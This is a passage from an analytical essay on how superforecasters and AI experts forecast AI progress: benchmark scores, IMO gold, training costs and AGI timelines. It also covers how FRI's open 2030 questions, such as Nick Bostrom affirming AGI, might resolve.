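Cotra warned in her essay that forecasters were about to be surprised again, because both of the tournament's groups had expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. She said in a footnote that this forecast still boggled her mind, and asked whether any reader could explain it. She thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. That may have been too high. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was $60 million, and even the fastest growth rate it considered likely would raise that to only about $220 million by 2025.

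One commenter read the superforecasters' rationales on spending as evidence of groupthink. In the commenter's experience, superforecasters deferred to each other a lot. The commenter thought they naturally picked up this habit in forecasting tournaments, because other superforecasters are usually right.

Some of what happened in the tournament fits this reading. The superforecasters' dates for advanced AI converged during the debate. The experts lowered their spending forecasts after discussion, as we would expect if they were deferring to people with better records. Reciprocal scoring also rewarded people for predicting what others would say.

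But the superforecasters' forecasts were already low in the first stage, when participants worked alone and had no one to defer to. At that stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Discussion then moved their forecasts in the right direction on both MATH and spending. If pressure to conform had been the main problem, their first-stage forecasts should have been better than their later ones.

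People outside the tournament made the same error independently, including Steinhardt, Wei and Hypermind's forecasters. Forecasters who use the same sources can also agree without deferring to each other. For example, many participants took chip prices from one outdated Wikipedia article and would have made the same mistake without discussing it.

The commenter could reply that the deference happened years earlier, when superforecasters were learning their methods, so working alone for a few weeks wouldn't undo it. This version is more plausible, but hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that they had all learned to expect slow change. A useful test would compare the spread of forecasts within teams with the spread between teams, before and after discussion. If members deferred to each other, each team should have settled around its own number.

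Groupthink could explain at most those of the experts' errors that grew during the debate. It may have made their spending forecasts worse, but it doesn't explain their MATH forecasts, which were higher than the superforecasters' from the start.

### Would more effort have helped?

Participants had only a few hours a week to answer many questions, and some of the superforecasters' errors, such as overlooking Minerva at first, look like the result of haste.

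Effort wasn't enough to prevent a low forecast in Steinhardt's case, however. He paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety's software didn't limit how wide the forecast could be. The group gave about a 75% chance that AI would score below 50.3% in 2026, but Google reached that score in June 2022.

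Research did improve at least one forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, at first gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. He raised this to 8% after looking up past problems and the scores needed for a medal, according to a clarification on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

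Lack of effort probably hurt the superforecasters more than the AI experts, because the superforecasters would have had to look up things the experts already knew. It could have affected both groups, but the Samotsvety forecast suggests that spending more time wouldn't have been enough to correct the error.

### Two public forecasts of Olympiad gold

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, had been arguing about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. They chose the Olympiad as a test, and Christiano gave their odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

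| Forecaster | Probability | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | AI reaches gold-medal standard by July 2025 |
| AI domain experts | 8.6% | The same |
| Christiano | under 8% | An AI built before an Olympiad held in 2022–2025 is able to win gold in it |
| Yudkowsky | over 16% | The same, in Christiano's summary |

The criteria differ in a few ways. The tournament asked for a date, and FRI accepted a publicly reported performance. Christiano and Yudkowsky were forecasting whether the ability would exist, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky originally meant the deadline to be the end of 2025, five months after that year's contest. He also rejected a requirement that the developer publish the system's code beforehand, because it could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed. None of these differences is likely to explain the gap between 2.3% and 16%.

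Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their odds months before Minerva appeared, whereas the tournament's participants could take it into account. Even so, Christiano's figure was about the same as the experts' and more than three times the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky did best, but he gave only a lower bound, which was far below 50%. He considered the result twice as likely as Christiano did, but a single result like this is weak evidence about which of them understands AI better.

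Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four Olympiads. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought AI was more likely to do this than to win a gold medal, because some types of problems that are hard for people are easy for machines. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems instead scored enough points for gold without solving the hardest problem.

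The mix of problems may have helped the two AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one more problem had been that hard, both systems would probably have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have seemed much more reasonable.

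### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score beforehand | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
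| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

(The first three starting scores include results that came out after some people had answered.)

The median forecasts for the five benchmarks were nearly right twice, too high once and too low twice. Participants could also give 80% intervals, and about 81% of these contained the result, which is excellent calibration. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals.

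These respondents were far more optimistic about AI than the tournament's participants. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, so optimism doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy.

Forecasts were more accurate when forecasters had more recent information. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

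Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the error on Cybench. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks.

The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains part of the error. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Even Cotra, who came third in the survey, was much too low on revenue, though somewhat too high on benchmarks, as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence.

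### Forecasts for 2026

FRI now runs a regular survey of AI forecasts. Its panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

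Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had solved three between them. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast was still too low, since the question resolves on the best score, but a lucky set of problems may have exaggerated the error.

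AI progress has nearly overtaken another forecast. In the spring of 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. The median expert predicted this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which it measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both medians could still be right, but only if progress is very slow for the rest of the year.

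In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra similarly reconsiders her January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided the prediction was wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

### How much of the error was the forecasters' own

On the three benchmark questions, the experts' forecasts averaged 30% and the superforecasters' averaged 12.2%, compared with the 50% expected of well-calibrated forecasters. The experts were therefore 20 points too low and the superforecasters 38 points too low. By this rough measure, a little over half of the superforecasters' shortfall was common to both groups. The common share was larger if a few very high forecasts raised the experts' average.

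The timing of the forecasts can't be the main reason for the underestimate these groups shared. In 2022, the experts expected MATH scores to rise from 50.3% to 80%, two-thirds of the actual rise. Respondents to the 2025 survey had seen two years of ChatGPT, but they still expected just 57% of the actual rise on Cybench and 74% on OSWorld.

The longer horizon made the error bigger but probably didn't cause it. If spending grows by 60% a year and a forecaster expects 20%, her forecast will be 25% too low after one year and 58% too low after three, even though her mistake about the growth rate is the same. Forecasters have also made large errors over a single year, as Hypermind's did in 2021.

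The rest of the superforecasters' shortfall was specific to them, and it may not last. In FRI's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

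## Which timeline questions are still open, and how do they stand now?

FRI plans to check several of the tournament's AI questions in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. In recent interviews he has described AI as close to human level and spoken of AGI as still to come. AI has probably passed some of the four tests for advanced AI, but chatbots have only passed Turing tests much easier than the tournament's version. In a 2026 FRI survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives this century. Those dates come from different people answering a different question, so they don't show that the 2022 participants changed their minds.

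### What FRI can check in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) names five AI questions to watch: when Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, when advanced AI will arrive, US spending on computer research and development, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The question about advanced AI has no deadline, so in 2030 FRI can only check whether advanced AI has arrived.

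FRI's list leaves out compute, but participants also forecast training costs, chip prices and efficiency for 2030. Spending on the largest training run may pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $250 million well before then. Epoch estimated that the largest run cost $60 million in 2023, and its range for annual cost growth is 34% to 91%. The cost would pass $250 million in about 2028 at the slowest rate and would have passed it in 2025 at the fastest.

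The economic indicators are harder to interpret, so a surprise on any of them would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Labour force participation counts people who have a job or are looking for one. If AI replaced a million office workers and all of them looked for new jobs, participation wouldn't change. Software's share of output could fall because of progress in AI. If AI halved the price of software and customers bought 50% more of it, sales would drop by a quarter. Research spending measures what companies put in, and they could spend heavily on research that produces nothing.

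### The four tests for advanced AI

FRI still considered the date of advanced AI an open question in September 2025. AI has come much closer to passing some of the four tests than others.

Of the tournament's tests, AI has most clearly passed the one on answering questions in diverse fields. In 2023, it matched the estimated score of specialists on MMLU. But the question's short wording requires only "high competency", with no pass mark. Metaculus' question on strong AGI, which shares some of the tournament's tests, requires an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. A model that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last would meet the first requirement, with an average of 91%, but fail the second.

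For the programming test, Metaculus requires a system to solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS on the first attempt. A solution counts only if it passes every check for its problem. Results on other benchmarks suggest this is within reach. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 solved a third of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, which are much harder than typical interview questions. This evidence is indirect, however, and if more than a tenth of the APPS problems had checks that reject correct programs, no system could reach 90% by writing correct ones.

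*Montezuma's Revenge* tests how much practice a system needs, with a limit of 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. In 2022, DeepMind researchers described MEME, a program that beat a human benchmark score on each of 57 Atari games, including this one, within 390 million frames per game. That is about 1,800 hours, or 18 times the limit, though MEME may have reached the benchmark on this game sooner. A general-purpose model might need much less practice because its training data includes written guides to the game, and the question's short wording doesn't rule that out. Of the four tests, only this one requires a system to improve with practice, so it comes closest to the learning on the job that Dwarkesh Patel thought AI models lacked.

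The Turing test is probably the hardest of the open questions. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a human persona, and 36% of the time when they hadn't. With the persona instructions, the model passed as human more often than the real person did, but the conversations were short and the judges weren't specialists in detecting machines.

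A judge has far more opportunities to detect a machine in two hours than in five minutes. If a machine has a 95% chance of getting through any five minutes undetected, and each stretch is independent, its chance of getting through all 24 stretches in two hours is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. An expert judge would also get better at choosing questions as the conversation went on.

These results come from different systems. MEME can't answer an exam question, and OpenAI didn't build GPT-4.5 to play Atari games. To settle the question, someone would have to run all four tests on one system and publish the results, which some teams had doubted anyone would bother to do.

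A 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor might at least prompt someone to run the Turing test. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass one by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews a computer and three people, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours of conversation.

### What Bostrom has said

In recent statements, Bostrom leans towards AGI being near. He told the *London Standard* that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI (reported in Al-Sibai 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). In an interview in French, he said that some systems already come close to human level, but said only that AI might one day surpass people in every field (Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*). He told Raskin that "all human skills will be surpassed" (*Interview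 with Nick Bostrom*), and on his website he describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off".

He has also written a paper on the best time to develop superintelligence. According to Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026), the paper divides the process into two phases, and the first lasts until full AGI is technically available. He doesn't say in any of these statements that AGI exists, and most of them make more sense if he thinks it doesn't yet.

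NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (September 2026) attributes to Bostrom the view that AI agents have attained human-like consciousness "for all practical purposes". Even if that is a fair summary, it wouldn't settle the tournament's question, because a system could be conscious without being able to do most intellectual work. But someone eager to see the question resolved might count the headline, and FRI would then have to decide how explicit an affirmation must be.

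FRI's choice of Bostrom to judge the question also matters. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, believes society may already have crossed the threshold into an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). If FRI had named Achiam in 2022, it might now be close to resolving the question as "yes", even with the same AI systems. OpenAI has an interest in the claim, which is a good reason to prefer an outsider, but any one person has their own idea of what counts as AGI and may change it.

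Bostrom also doesn't have to give a verdict. He might conclude in 2029 that AGI exists and not say so publicly until 2031. Forecasters therefore had to predict both whether AGI would exist by 2030 and whether Bostrom would say so in time, and readers can't separate the two predictions in their answers. One forecaster might think AGI has a 20% chance of existing by 2030 and that Bostrom would say so in time in half of those cases. Another might think the chance is 10% and that he would certainly say so in time. Both would answer 10%, although the first considers AGI by 2030 twice as likely.

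### The dates in FRI's 2026 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has a newer panel that avoids relying on one person. In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel's members how likely it was that over half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. FRI also asked when this would happen, if it does, and the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

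The 2047 date isn't directly comparable with the 2060 date that superforecasters gave for advanced AI in 2022, because the 2026 dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecast becomes about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065. A straight line between those figures reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date FRI reports. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies medians from two separate questions.

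We can also apply the same condition to the 2022 forecasts about Bostrom. The superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2100. A straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2100 reaches half of that, 37.4%, in about 2066. Without the condition, the line reaches 50% in 2077, so the condition alone moves the date 11 years earlier.

| Group | 2022: Bostrom affirms AGI, if he does so by 2100 | 2026: most of the panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 |
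|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2066 | 2047 |
| AI experts | 2049 | 2050 |

(The 2022 dates are calculated with straight lines between the group medians.)

On this comparison, the experts' date hardly changed, while the superforecasters' date moved 19 years earlier and is now slightly before the experts'. That fits with other signs that superforecasters have become less sceptical about AI, but the two columns differ in what they measure and whom FRI asked.

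In 2026, FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote in FRI's post instead describes beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, a higher standard that needn't cover every occupation.) The 2022 tests for advanced AI set no cost limit and didn't mention occupations, so a machine could pass them all without being able to do an accountant's job well. If the 2026 definition is harder to meet, a forecaster who hadn't changed her mind about AI should have given a later date in 2026, which makes the superforecasters' earlier date more striking.

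The respondents also differed. The 2026 experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, whereas only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question in 2022. Both sets of superforecasters have ties to the Good Judgment Project, but membership isn't fixed. Good Judgment Inc. adds people who do very well on its public forecasting site, according to Murphy and colleagues. Some of the 2022 superforecasters may be on the new panel, but FRI doesn't report their answers separately.

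FRI does have evidence that the same people changed their minds on a related question over a shorter period. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040. They used statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

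In nine months, the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half of the gap between them. Most individual answers changed little, with 74% of all the participants FRI compared staying within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

The original participants have not given two sets of date forecasts that can be compared. Hadshar noted in a 2023 write-up that they had stopped updating their forecasts and that FRI planned to run the tournament again. FRI's end-of-tournament survey was too early to capture their reaction to the next few years of AI, and it used different definitions. To find out whether the 2022 superforecasters still expect advanced AI in 2060, FRI would have to ask them the original question again.

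### What 2030 could do to the 1% and 9% forecasts

The AI domain experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, that result will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast, so a reader who had no preference between the two would become 90% sure that the experts' was the better guide. Both groups would still have poor Brier scores, 0.83 for the experts and 0.98 for the superforecasters, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

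If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have the better score, at 0.0001 against 0.0081, but the result will be very weak evidence that their forecast was better. The two forecasts put the probability of this outcome at 99% and 91%, a ratio of only about 1.09 to 1, so the same reader would end up 52% sure that the superforecasters' forecast was better. Even if the chance of AGI by 2030 really was 9%, the answer would be "no" about ten times out of 11.

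Giving the two forecasts equal weight puts the chance of a "yes" at 5%. A reader can therefore expect to learn very little about the two groups from this question in 2030, unless she thinks developments since 2022 have made a "yes" much more likely than either group thought.

The date of advanced AI could be more informative, if somebody runs the tests. The experts' 90% interval begins in 2029 and the superforecasters' in 2035. A system that passed all four tests in 2030 would surprise both groups, but the superforecasters more. If Bostrom were still unconvinced that year, his silence would slightly favour the superforecasters, while the arrival of advanced AI would favour the experts.
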